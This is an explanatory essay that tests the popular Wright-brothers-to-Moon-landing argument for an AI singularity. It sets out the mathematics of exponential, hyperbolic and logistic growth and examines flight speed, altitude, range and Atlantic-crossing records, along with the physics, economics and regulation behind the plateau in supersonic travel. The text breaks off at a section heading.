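# Does the history of technology point to an AI singularity? The Wright brothers' flight and other tests of geometric growth

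## What geometric growth and a singularity are

A technological singularity is a supposed future period in which machine intelligence makes technology change too fast for people to follow or predict. One popular argument for expecting it is based on the history of technology, and flight is the most common example. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in December 1903, and astronauts walked on the Moon 66 years later, in July 1969. Proponents conclude that such quick progress must be geometric and that, if it continues, artificial intelligence (AI) will make it too fast for people to keep up with.

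AIN's *Aviation's Astonishing Leap* (2013), a post on an aviation news site, compares the 120 feet flown in 12 seconds at Kitty Hawk with the journey of almost a quarter of a million miles to the Moon. It also asks whether a leap of the same size will come by 2035, which will be as far from the Moon landing as the Moon landing was from the first flight. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), an essay by the researcher Max Roser, also pairs the first flight with the Moon landing and describes a "continuous acceleration" over the last millennia. Roser also argues that artificial intelligence might squeeze decades of change into a year, because intelligence is the main driver of innovation. This argument rests on a mechanism, so it could hold even if the acceleration in the historical record turned out to be an illusion, and it could fail even if the acceleration is real.

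"Ever faster" progress can also refer to three claims of different strength. The weakest is that progress is non-linear, with larger gains in later years than in earlier ones. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 fits this claim, with gains of 3, 5, 7 and 9, but its growth rate falls from 300% at the first step to 56% at the last. A stronger claim is that progress is geometric (or exponential), meaning that the percentage growth rate stays constant, and so does the doubling time. The strongest is that the growth rate itself rises. Only a rising growth rate can take a curve to infinity at a finite date, and it doesn't always do so. We can't tell which claim is right from the years 1903 and 1969 alone, because a curve of each kind can be drawn through two points.

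### Four growth curves

Let y be the metric used to measure progress, such as top speed, and let dy/dt be its rate of increase. Under linear growth, dy/dt is constant, so the metric gains the same amount every year and its percentage growth rate falls as it gets bigger.

Exponential growth follows dy/dt = ay. The quantity y grows at a rate that is a fixed fraction a of its current value, which gives y = y0·e^(at), where y0 is the starting value. The doubling time is ln 2 / a, or about 0.69/a, whatever the size of y. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years and one growing 7% a year doubles in about ten. An exponential curve will pass any given number if the growth lasts long enough, but its value is finite at every date.

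Hyperbolic growth follows dy/dt = ay^(1+B), with B above zero. Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is ay^B, which rises with y instead of staying constant. Moving the y terms to one side and the t terms to the other, then integrating, gives 1/y^B = 1/y0^B − aBt. The right-hand side falls in a straight line over time and reaches zero at T = 1/(aB·y0^B). As 1/y^B approaches zero, y grows without limit, so T is the equation's finite-time singularity.

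If B = 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and the endless series adds up to 200 years. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 2 after 100 years, 4 after 150, 8 after 175 and 200 after 199. The equation has no finite value at year 200. A quantity with a constant doubling time of 100 years also reaches 2 after a century, but it reaches only 4 in year 200 and 1,024 in year 1,000. The two are never far apart during the first century. At year 50 the hyperbolic curve is at 1.33, slightly below the exponential at 1.41.

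Smaller values of B also give a singularity, but it comes later and the values are much harder to detect. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so with B = 0.1 each is about 7% shorter. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the quantity becomes infinite about 1,490 years after the start, and it has to grow about a thousandfold before its doubling time halves. With a record of only three or four doublings and ordinary measurement error, this growth would be very hard to distinguish from plain exponential growth.

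For a quantity to become infinite at a finite date, its doubling times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Doubling times of 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on) keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg describes the same borderline with equations in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. If the growth rate of a quantity y rises in proportion to the logarithm of y, the result is a double exponential, which is extremely steep but finite at every date. If the growth rate rises with the square of the logarithm, y becomes infinite at a finite date. A rising growth rate therefore does not by itself imply a singularity, even in a mathematical model.

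David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an analysis for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, repeats a quip by the economist Robert Solow that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually, and another for it to pass any stated bound "before Christmas". Economists have tended to pick equations that don't reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg cites the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who ruled out every law of this family for the growth of knowledge except the exponential. If B is above zero, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date, and if B is below zero, it has to start from nothing at some past date.

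Sandberg replies that a growth law doesn't need to hold for all time, which seems right. The equations of gravity also give infinities in some places, and physicists still use them everywhere else. Roodman likewise reads the infinity as a sign that the model is no longer accurate, because some factor it neglected has begun to matter. For instance, inventions take time to spread, and such a delay is enough to replace infinity with a finite but enormous number, which could still mean a very strange world to live in.

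The logistic curve, or S-curve, follows dy/dt = ay(1 − y/K), where K is a ceiling. While y is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, that term shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. Growth is fastest at y = K/2. Both curves below start at 1 with the same a, and time is measured in doubling periods of the exponential.

| Doubling periods | Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 |
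|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

After five doublings the two curves differ by 3%, which is probably less than the error in most historical measurements. They differ clearly only once the logistic quantity has passed about a tenth of its ceiling. Early data also give little help in estimating the ceiling, because raising it tenfold, to 10,000, changes the value after five periods only from 31.0 to 31.9.

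Physical growth must eventually slow. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so its growth cannot stay exponential for ever. But that limit is too remote to help date anything, and whether knowledge has a ceiling is an open question. Successive S-curves can also add up to continued growth. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, whose 1975 work Sandberg summarises, argued that growth in power, speed and several other domains had been faster than exponential overall while consisting of smaller logistic curves, one for each technology. A flattening curve for one kind of engine therefore does not show that the whole field is slowing.

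### What people mean by a singularity

The best-known early use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article about the mathematician by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958). The article recalls a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam paraphrases the conversation in one sentence and doesn't date it. He also described a first draft of the article as "written in haste" in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (Ulam, 1957), so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording.

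Still, both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite. If von Neumann meant the term technically, the idea was closer to a breakdown of prediction than to a quantity without limit. Ulam adds that von Neumann forecast politics by a sort of "analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Most of his guesses about the Second World War came true, but the calamity he expected almost immediately afterwards did not happen.

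The British statistician Irving John Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term with Good's mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded" and argued that greater-than-human intelligence would cause it. That intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge thought von Neumann had apparently meant only normal progress, which would lead to no more than a glut of technical riches. He argued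 for runaway progress by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems slowly, and people solve many of them thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would have a similar advantage over people.

Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He used the feedback to explain what would happen after that. If the singularity did not happen, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would then have very powerful machines and a golden age, but also "an end of progress".

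Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature that followed. One is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg finds few people, if any, consider plausible. Another is a loss of predictability, which doesn't imply any particular growth curve. A third is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster. The word also has a looser sense, accelerating change, which includes Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". The analyst Theodore Modis uses it for the midpoint of a logistic curve, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow.

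One of these meanings can hold without the others. Sandberg gives the example of machine ability rising in a straight line while human ability stays the same. Machines would eventually surpass humans, perhaps with drastic consequences, without any acceleration. He also cautions that long-run historical data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a loss of predictability, because fitting such data assumes that the singularity grows out of a large process already under way. On that view, even a perfect exponential in the history of flight would neither strengthen nor weaken Good's argument. This may be slightly too strong, since past records can show how much research each improvement required, which bears on whether a feedback loop would speed up or slow down.

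In 2026, whether the singularity had arrived depended heavily on the definition. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and the entrepreneur Elon Musk agreed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) used the word to mean machines accelerating their own evolution. It reported in August that machines were not yet doing this entirely on their own, because people still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) said the singularity had not arrived, because AI could not yet make itself smarter.

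Kurzweil and Altman disagree about how sudden the singularity should be. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break. Altman describes a change that begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. His claim is hard to test because almost any new capability can count as a sign of such a change. None of these speakers predicts that anything will become infinite.

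### What to ask of a timeline

A growth rate can be calculated and extrapolated only after choosing a metric. Distance grew from 120 feet on the Wright brothers' first flight to nearly a quarter of a million miles on Apollo 11, which is about 23 doublings in 66 years, or one every 2.8 years. Trip duration grew from 12 seconds to eight days over the same period, which is about 16 doublings, or one every four years or so. Neither figure has a better claim to be the rate of progress in flight.

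It also matters where the data start and stop, and why those points were chosen. Logistic growth looks exponential if the measurements stop early enough. Ending the data at the Moon landing makes growth look faster, because people remember that date for the record it set.

Lists of great inventions depend on who chose the entries. Sandberg warns that people have more information about recent times and may find recent events more dramatic, so the gaps between "important" events can shrink towards the present even if nothing sped up. The choice of model adds another bias, since people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try curves that contain one. Roser's timeline shows how much also depends on presentation. One turn of its spiral covers 200,000 years, but Roser unrolled it for the last 12,000 years and stretched the scale again from 1800, openly explaining that nearly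 all the inventions would crowd into one corner on an even scale.

Finally, we need to know what drove the growth, because without a known cause we can't predict when the curve will bend. If each generation of a technology helped engineers build the next, there was a feedback loop that the growth equations can describe. If the technology improved because governments or firms kept raising the budget, the pace depended on their continued funding. Sandberg's firmest finding is that even slightly increasing returns in a loop (a B just above zero) can produce radical growth. For AI, the strength of the loop therefore matters more than the steepness of any curve drawn through older inventions.

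## Flight records since the Wright brothers

Speed is the easiest part of the flight comparison to check, because one organisation has kept official records almost from the start. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), founded in Paris in 1905, recognised its first speed record in November 1906, when the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont flew at about 26 mph. The Wrights flew on 17 December 1903, before the FAI existed, so the first row below is their own estimate. It comes from the telegram Orville sent his father that day, reproduced in Wright State University Libraries' *December 17 1903 success four flights* (2017).

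| Date | Aircraft | Speed (mph) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | Wright Flyer (estimate) | 31 | |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 469 | 9 years |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 2,070 | 12 years |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird | 2,193 | 135 years |
| December 2026 | no new record | 2,193 | no growth |

The record rose from 31 to 469 mph in 35 years. That is 3.9 doublings, or one about every nine years, which works out to growth of about 8% a year. Growth then slowed to just under 6% a year until 1965 and to about 0.5% a year until 1976. The YF-12A was a predecessor of the SR-71, so the last two records belong to almost the same design, and top speed had levelled off by the mid-1960s.

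Official records are only a lower limit on what an aircraft can do. *Absolute Blackbirds* (Rhodes, 2011) describes the SR-71's 1976 record flight as the US Air Force's way of marking the country's bicentennial with something a crew could manage on a typical training sortie. The official speed is the average of two runs over a 25 km course, one in each direction. The SR-71 had to stay within 150 feet of a set altitude, and one engine shut down during the second run. Other pilots flew the SR-71 faster outside official attempts, and one claimed to have passed Mach 3.5 (three and a half times the speed of sound) over Libya in 1986. Even that is only about 6% above the record flight's Mach 3.3.

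From 1903 to 1965, the speed record rose 67-fold in just over 61 years, doubling every 10.1 years. If that growth had continued for the same length of time, to September 2026, the record would have risen another 67-fold, to about 140,000 mph. That is over five times escape speed, the roughly 25,000 mph at which an object can leave Earth for good without further thrust. The forecast is more than 60 times the actual record. By 1976, the same growth rate would already have given about 4,500 mph, twice the actual record at the time.

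That same September, D'Urso and Cenciotti (2026), in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?*, reported that NASA had taken an SR-71 off display and, according to unnamed sources, had been exploring whether it could fly again. NASA did not confirm this, though its administrator, Jared Isaacman, had just said the agency was "getting back in the business of flying high and fast again". The SR-71 was designed in the 1960s and would be one of the fastest jets in the air if it flew again.

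### The choice of starting speed

Some lists give the Wrights' speed as 6.8 mph instead of 31 mph. Both figures are reasonable, because the first is speed over the ground and the second is speed through the air. *How We Made the First Flight* (Orville Wright, 1913) gives the ground speed as ten feet per second, or 6.8 mph, against a wind of more than 35 feet per second. The airspeed was therefore over 45 feet per second, or about 31 mph.

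If the starting speed is 6.8 mph, the doubling time for 1903 to 1965 falls from 10.1 years to 7.4, and the forecast for 2026 rises from 140,000 mph to 630,000 mph. Because 2026 is about as far from 1965 as 1965 is from 1903, the forecast multiplies the 1965 speed by its ratio to the starting speed. A starting speed 4.6 times too low therefore makes the forecast 4.6 times too high.

Airspeed is a better measure here than ground speed because the wings and engine work against the air. A strong enough headwind could have brought the Flyer's ground speed to zero without making it a worse machine. Later record attempts averaged runs in opposite directions to cancel out the wind. The uncertainty about the airspeed is small. The US National Park Service's *1903-The First Flight* gives 34 mph, which changes the doubling time only to 10.4 years.

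The distance of the first flight has the same problem. Orville Wright calculated that the 120 feet he flew was equivalent to 540 feet in calm air, and his brother Wilbur covered 852 feet over the ground later that day. Flight distance up to the Moon landing doubled every 3.2 years if measured from Wilbur's flight, compared with every 2.8 years if measured from the 120-foot flight.

### Growth before 1965

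The flight comparison might still hold for the decades before the plateau, but a few more official records show that doubling times varied a lot around the averages of 9 and 12 years.

| Period | Record (mph) | Average gain (mph per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903–1913 | 31 to 127 | 10 | 5 years |
| 1913–1923 | 127 to 267 | 14 | 9 years |
| 1923–1934 | 267 to 441 | 16 | 15 years |
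| 1934–1955 | 441 to 822 | 18 | 23 years |
| 1955–1965 | 822 to 2,070 | 129 | 7 years |

Under geometric growth, the doubling time would stay the same. Instead, it lengthened from 5 years to 23 over the first half-century, while the yearly gain rose only from 10 mph to 18. This growth is much closer to linear than exponential. In the following decade, the yearly gain was about seven times as large. If the record had kept rising at 16 mph a year after 1955, it would have been less than 1,000 mph in 1965. The whole period therefore looks geometric largely because of its last ten years.

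AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, part of the research group's search for precedents for sudden progress in AI, also fits a straight line to the early records. It finds that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955 and 129 mph a year from 1955 to 1965. The change came with a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, which flew at 1,132 mph in March 1956, 310 mph faster than the record set seven months before. This was a discontinuity of 19 years, meaning that the jump equaled 19 years of progress at the earlier rate of 16 mph a year.

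The size of the jump, however, depends on the curve it is measured against. An exponential drawn from 1903 to 1955 doubles every 11 years, and the Fairey Delta 2's gain equalled only about five years of progress on that trend. The average of 129 mph a year also includes the jump. From March 1956 to May 1965 the average gain was about 103 mph a year, which is still over six times the old rate. So growth sped up on either curve, but the faster growth lasted about a decade.

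### From propellers to rockets

Three kinds of engine produced these speeds. The Me 209 of 1939 had a piston engine that drove a propeller. The tips of a propeller's blades turn as well as travel forwards, so they reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does. Shock waves then form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power. In 2017, 78 years after the Me 209's flight, a modified P-51 fighter with the same kind of propulsion reached 532 mph, which was about 13% faster.

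A jet first set the official speed record in November 1945, when a Gloster Meteor reached 606 mph. A jet engine compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards. With no propeller, it can push an aircraft well past the speed of sound. But it needs air, and the air entering it gets hotter as the aircraft flies faster. The FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) gives an engine temperature of nearly 427°C for the SR-71's record flight.

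A rocket carries its own oxidiser, the substance that lets its fuel burn, so it needs no air and works in space. But it uses up its supply very quickly. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), the engines of the American rocket planes burned for only one or two minutes, and the planes had to launch from a carrier aircraft in flight. These limits made them useful for little except research.

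The official speeds above exclude rocket planes, which were often much faster. The German Me 163 reached 624 mph in secret in October 1941. In December 1953 the American pilot Chuck Yeager flew the Bell X-1A at 1,650 mph, when the official record was 755 mph. The X-15 reached about 4,520 mph in October 1967, more than twice the speed of any official record before or since.

Including these aircraft gives the best case for geometric growth in flight. The record then doubles about every nine years, both up to 1939 and from 1939 to 1967. The sudden jump of 1956 also disappears, since the X-1A had already flown faster than the Fairey Delta 2. But growth still slows within the propeller era, and the plateau starts only two years later, in 1967 instead of 1965. No crewed aircraft has since flown faster than the X-15, unless we count the Space Shuttle, which came back from orbit at about 17,500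 mph.

If we count spacecraft, the top speed grew faster and stopped growing more abruptly. A crew bound for the Moon has to leave Earth at close to escape speed, so the astronauts of Apollo 8, the first people to travel there, reached nearly 25,000 mph in December 1968. The top speed had doubled every 6.7 years on average since 1903, when it was 31 mph. At that rate, it would reach about 9 million mph in 2026, more than 1% of the speed of light. But the astronauts who flew round the Moon in April 2026 needed almost the same speed as those of 1968.

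Including uncrewed aircraft shows some further growth in speed. NASA's X-43A reached 6,755 mph in November 2004 with a scramjet, a jet engine in which the air stays supersonic throughout. Compared with the SR-71 in 1976, this is a doubling every 17 years, about half the earlier pace. But the X-43A also needed an air launch, and its record for a free-flying craft with an air-breathing engine has stood for 22 years.

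The popular comparison between the Wright brothers' flight and the Moon landing joins the beginning of aviation to the high point of rocketry. The Wright Flyer had wings, propellers and a 12-horsepower piston engine, and the Apollo launcher used none of them. Large rockets came mostly from missile programmes. The one that carried Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, was a version of the Soviet R-7 missile. A curve from Kitty Hawk to the Moon therefore doesn't show how quickly one kind of machine improved.

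Jets took over from propellers much as Meyer and Vallée's picture of successive S-curves would suggest, and rockets surpassed both. But a forecast based on that picture depends on another technology arriving in time. Nothing faster than the chemical rocket has arrived for crewed flight in the 57 years since the Moon landing.

### Distance from Earth

In April 1970 the crew of Apollo 13 went 400,171 km from Earth, farther than anyone before them. The record lasted until 6 April 2026, when the four astronauts of Artemis II passed it during a flight round the Moon, as OPB's *Artemis II kicks off trip around the moon* (2026) reported. Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission reaches greatest distance from Earth* puts their farthest point at around 406,771 km. The record therefore grew by 1.6% in 56 years, and at that rate it would take about 2,400 years to double.

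Nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit between Apollo 17 in December 1972 and Artemis II. NASA (2026) quotes the Artemis II astronaut Jeremy Hansen challenging "this generation and the next to make sure this record is not long-lived".

The two distances are close because both crews looped round the far side of the Moon without landing, so the Moon's position and the shape of the loop largely determined how far they went. A better spacecraft on the same trip would not have gone much farther. Mars, the next obvious destination, is about 55 million km away at its closest, well over a hundred times the Artemis II distance. A single crewed flight there would make growth look explosive again. Distance from Earth is therefore a poor metric for steady progress, because it can understate or overstate it. The 1.6% increase doesn't measure how much spacecraft have improved since 1970.

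Still, flight comes closest to supporting the strongest claim, that the growth rate itself rises, in the earlier part of this record. AI Impacts has collected the greatest heights that people have reached, starting with mountaineers. The table below begins in 1803, when a hot-air balloon first went higher than the climbers. Its doubling times come from AI Impacts' figures and the Artemis II flight.

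| Period | Main technology | Greatest height (km) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1803–1935 | balloons | 7.3 to 22 | 80 years |
| 1951–March 1961 | rocket planes | 24 to 51 | 9 years |
| April 1961–December 1968 | spacecraft | 327 to 377,349 | 9 months |
| April 1970–April 2026 | spacecraft | 400,171 to 406,771 | 2,400 years |

Up to 1968 the doubling time shrank with each new technology, much as it would on a hyperbolic curve. If the nine-month doubling time had continued after Apollo 8, a crew would have passed Neptune around 1979, or even sooner if the doubling time had kept shrinking. Instead, the growth stopped within sixteen months of Apollo 8, so extrapolating from more than 150 years of accelerating growth would have given the wrong forecast for the next ten.

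The size of the jumps in this record also depends on a judgement about which earlier flights belong in the trend. AI Impacts counts Gagarin's flight in April 1961 as a 23-year discontinuity on the trend set by rocket planes. But the X-15 had been improving faster than earlier rocket planes, and on its trend alone the jump shrinks to five years. For Apollo 8, the group gives five years if the spaceflight trend starts in 1964, and 19 if it also includes Gagarin. With only three or four points in a trend, including one more flight can change the estimate almost fourfold.

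### Crossing the Atlantic

Of these records, flight produced the largest jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In June 1919 the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight, from Newfoundland to Ireland, in a modified bomber. The flight took about 16 hours at an average of 106 knots (122 mph), roughly four times the speed of the best passenger liners. AI Impacts calculates that this was worth 351 years of progress at the previous rate, because the plane was 80 knots faster than ships, which had been gaining only about a fifth of a knot a year.

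*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the 1919 jump in the Atlantic speed record by the range of aeroplanes. They had not suddenly become much faster that year, but a plane could not set a record for crossing the ocean until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 mph, which the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a large jump. But planes kept getting faster before they could make the crossing, so when their range became sufficient, the record rose by all those years of speed gains at once.

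Other flight records support this explanation. The Wrights flew 24 miles in October 1905. The longest flight by a plane was 145 miles in 1909, 628 miles in 1912 and 1,181 miles in June 1914, just before the First World War. Alcock and Brown flew 1,884 miles. The record distance had therefore doubled about every 2.2 years on average, with nothing like a jump of three and a half centuries. The war may also have affected the timing, because the *Daily Mail* suspended its large prize for the crossing until peace returned.

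Range did not keep up this pace either. An Italian plane flew 8,038 miles in 1939, and in 1986 the American *Voyager* flew 24,987 miles around the world without refuelling. Range doubled about every ten years from 1919 to 1939, but only about every 29 years from 1939 to 1986.

Missiles produced a similar jump when they could first cross the ocean. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts estimates that it put the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can only go far if it starts very fast. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Missiles therefore could not have first crossed the ocean at the speed of a plane and then improved gradually. Grace adds that anyone who had followed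 the growth of rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

After 1919 the passenger record rose in smaller steps. The Focke-Wulf Condor, a German airliner, crossed the Atlantic at 174 knots in 1938, and the Lockheed Constellation at 288 knots in 1945. The supersonic airliner Concorde then reached 1,035 knots in 1973, which AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity of 19 years. The group found no records for the 15 years before Concorde, so slightly faster ordinary jets may be missing from its list. The gap probably matters little, because the fastest subsonic crossing the group knows of, made in 1979 by an aircraft built in 1965, was much slower than Concorde's. If a similar flight had taken place in 1965, Concorde would still have been about 20 years ahead of the trend.

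Concorde held the record for only about a year. In 1974 an SR-71 flew from New York to London in 1 hour 54 minutes, at 1,569 knots, which is still the fastest crossing. The record speed across the Atlantic had doubled about every 14 years since Alcock and Brown's flight. If that growth had continued, a crossing in 2026 would take less than ten minutes.

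## Why flight slowed and what the comparison can show

An airliner takes about seven hours to fly from New York to London in 2026. Concorde took just under three and a half in 1977, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), so the fastest scheduled crossing now takes about twice as long as it did then.

A physical limit would stop aircraft from flying faster no matter how much money was spent. A demand limit would apply if engineers could build a faster aircraft but too few people would pay for it or tolerate its noise. The two are hard to separate in flight because physics largely determines how much it costs to fly faster.

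### Drag and heat

The drag on an aircraft of a given shape rises with the square of its speed. The power needed to overcome it is drag times speed, so it rises with the cube, and doubling the speed at the same altitude takes eight times the power. The Messerschmitt Me 209 of 1939 flew 15 times as fast as the Wright Flyer. With the Flyer's shape, it would have needed some 42,000 horsepower, about 3,500 times the Flyer's 12. It had about 2,000, and a sleeker body and much smaller wings made up most of the difference. Once an aircraft is smooth, however, there is little drag left to remove.

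As an aircraft nears the speed of sound, the air cannot move out of the way in time and forms shock waves, which add drag. Most airliners cruise at around Mach 0.8 to 0.85, just below the speed at which this extra drag climbs steeply.

Heat is the other problem. When air comes to rest against an aircraft's nose, its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) rises by a factor of 1 + 0.2M², where M is the Mach number. Air at cruising height is about 217 kelvins, or −56°C. At the nose it reaches about −25°C at Mach 0.85, 120°C at Concorde's Mach 2.02, and 415°C at the SR-71's Mach 3.3. That last figure is close to the engine temperature that the FAI reported for the record flight. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken well below that temperature, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium.

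These obstacles could be overcome, but each step up in speed needed more power and more expensive materials. The X-15 flew at twice the SR-71's speed, and the Space Shuttle withstood much greater heat on its return from orbit.

### Concorde's economics

An aircraft in level flight needs thrust equal to its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. That ratio was about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2 and about 17 for a Boeing 747 at its cruising speed, so Concorde needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne of aircraft. Its engines were very efficient at Mach 2, which partly made up for this, but fuel still accounted for about half of its take-off weight. Its 100 or so passengers and their luggage accounted for about a twentieth. A 747 crossing the Atlantic burned roughly as much fuel as Concorde and carried about four times as many people.

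Concorde flew scheduled services from 1976 to 2003. *A NASA különleges felvételt osztott meg egy kísérleti gépről* (2026), a report on the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, attributes the disappearance of supersonic travel to a combination of cost, fuel use, noise and regulation. Concorde also entered service at a bad time, soon after the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974.

There was some demand for supersonic travel. Concorde drew its passengers from first and business class, according to *Supersonic again*, an opinion piece from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, but a fleet of only fourteen aircraft limited how many it could carry. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde, but it did not have to repay the cost of development, which the British and French governments had covered. Engineers had solved the technical problem, but airlines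 bought far fewer aircraft than expected. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, which was too high by a factor of more than 30.

### Sonic booms and the return of supersonic projects

The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over US land in 1973. Military test flights had produced loud sonic booms, and the public had complained of annoyance and damage, according to Aerospace America. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which left fewer customers to share the cost of developing an aircraft. But the ban cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress had already cut off funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and the ban never applied over the open Atlantic, where no supersonic airliner has flown since 2003.

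The ban may now be ending. A June 2025 executive order directed the FAA to repeal it by 3 December 2025 (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). The agency published its proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, seven months late, on 2 July 2026. It would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about 1.9 pounds per square foot, roughly 17 times that limit. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) describes the limit as an interim first step, with rules for take-off and landing still to follow. In July 2026, a bill that would require the FAA to permit boomless flights was awaiting action in the Senate (DLA Piper, *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight*, 2026).

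One way to meet such a limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. TecnoAndroid's *Boom Supersonic, United dubita del debutto di Overture nel 2029* (2026) explains that, at high altitude and in the right atmospheric conditions, the shock waves then bend upwards and mostly miss the ground. They bend because sound travels faster in the warmer air below, at about 340 metres per second near sea level compared with 295 at cruising height. An aircraft flying between those two speeds is supersonic at its own height but slower than sound at the surface. In still air on a standard day, the method therefore works only up to about Mach 1.15. The XB-1, a small demonstrator from the American company Boom Supersonic, first flew supersonically in January 2025 and did so again a few weeks later without an audible boom on the ground. Mach 1.15 is only about 35% faster than today's airliners, so this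 method would not bring Concorde's speed to overland routes.

NASA's X-59 might permit a higher speed. Its long nose and other features should keep the shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground hear a thump instead of a boom. It first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026, but the booms of the F-15 fighter accompanying it drowned out its sound, as NASA (2026) acknowledged. Its target was Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, which it reached a week later, according to Cameron (2026) in *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*. By late October it had flown as fast as Mach 1.53, and AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) reported that the sound measurements and the flights over selected communities were still ahead. It is therefore not yet known whether people will accept the thump.

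Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is the most direct test of demand. Boom plans for it to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, at fares comparable to today's business class. New Atlas counts 130 orders and pre-orders, but the airlines have paid non-refundable deposits of undisclosed size only for the option to buy, according to UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029*. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and three other engine makers declined to take its place. Boeing and Airbus have no competing aircraft in development.

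Boom is now developing its own engine and first ran the prototype core on 21 November 2026. The first product to use the core will be a gas turbine that generates electricity for data centres. Boom hopes turbine sales will help pay for its airliner, Overture, though it lost a $1.25 billion turbine order in September. Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, an Overture customer, said in March that the airliner had a 50-50 chance of entering service, and in October that it would miss its 2029 target.

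These projects suggest that the limit on speed isn't purely physical, since small teams can build supersonic aircraft and may be able to make them quieter. But the projects give little sign of renewed growth in speed. Overture would fly slower than Concorde, and at about half the SR-71's record speed. If Overture fails, the cause will probably be the cost of the engine or too few buyers.

### Government money

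Governments paid for spacecraft and the fastest aircraft. NASA's share of US federal spending rose from about 0.5% in 1960 to 4.4% in 1966 and is now below 0.4%. The drop in share exaggerates the cut because total federal spending has grown so much, but after inflation NASA's budget is still less than half of what it was in 1966. Much of the growth in spaceflight records in the 1960s came from the rise in NASA's spending, which had to stop because, at the same rate, NASA would have used up the entire federal budget by about 1975.

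Military demand for speed also weakened early. The United States gave up its plan for a fleet of XB-70 Mach 3 bombers in 1961, largely because missiles could reach the same targets sooner. Satellites later took over much of the SR-71's work. Top speed had levelled off about 25 years before the Cold War ended around 1990, so the end of the Cold War cannot explain the plateau, though it may help explain why no government has since paid for a faster crewed aircraft.

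### What kept improving

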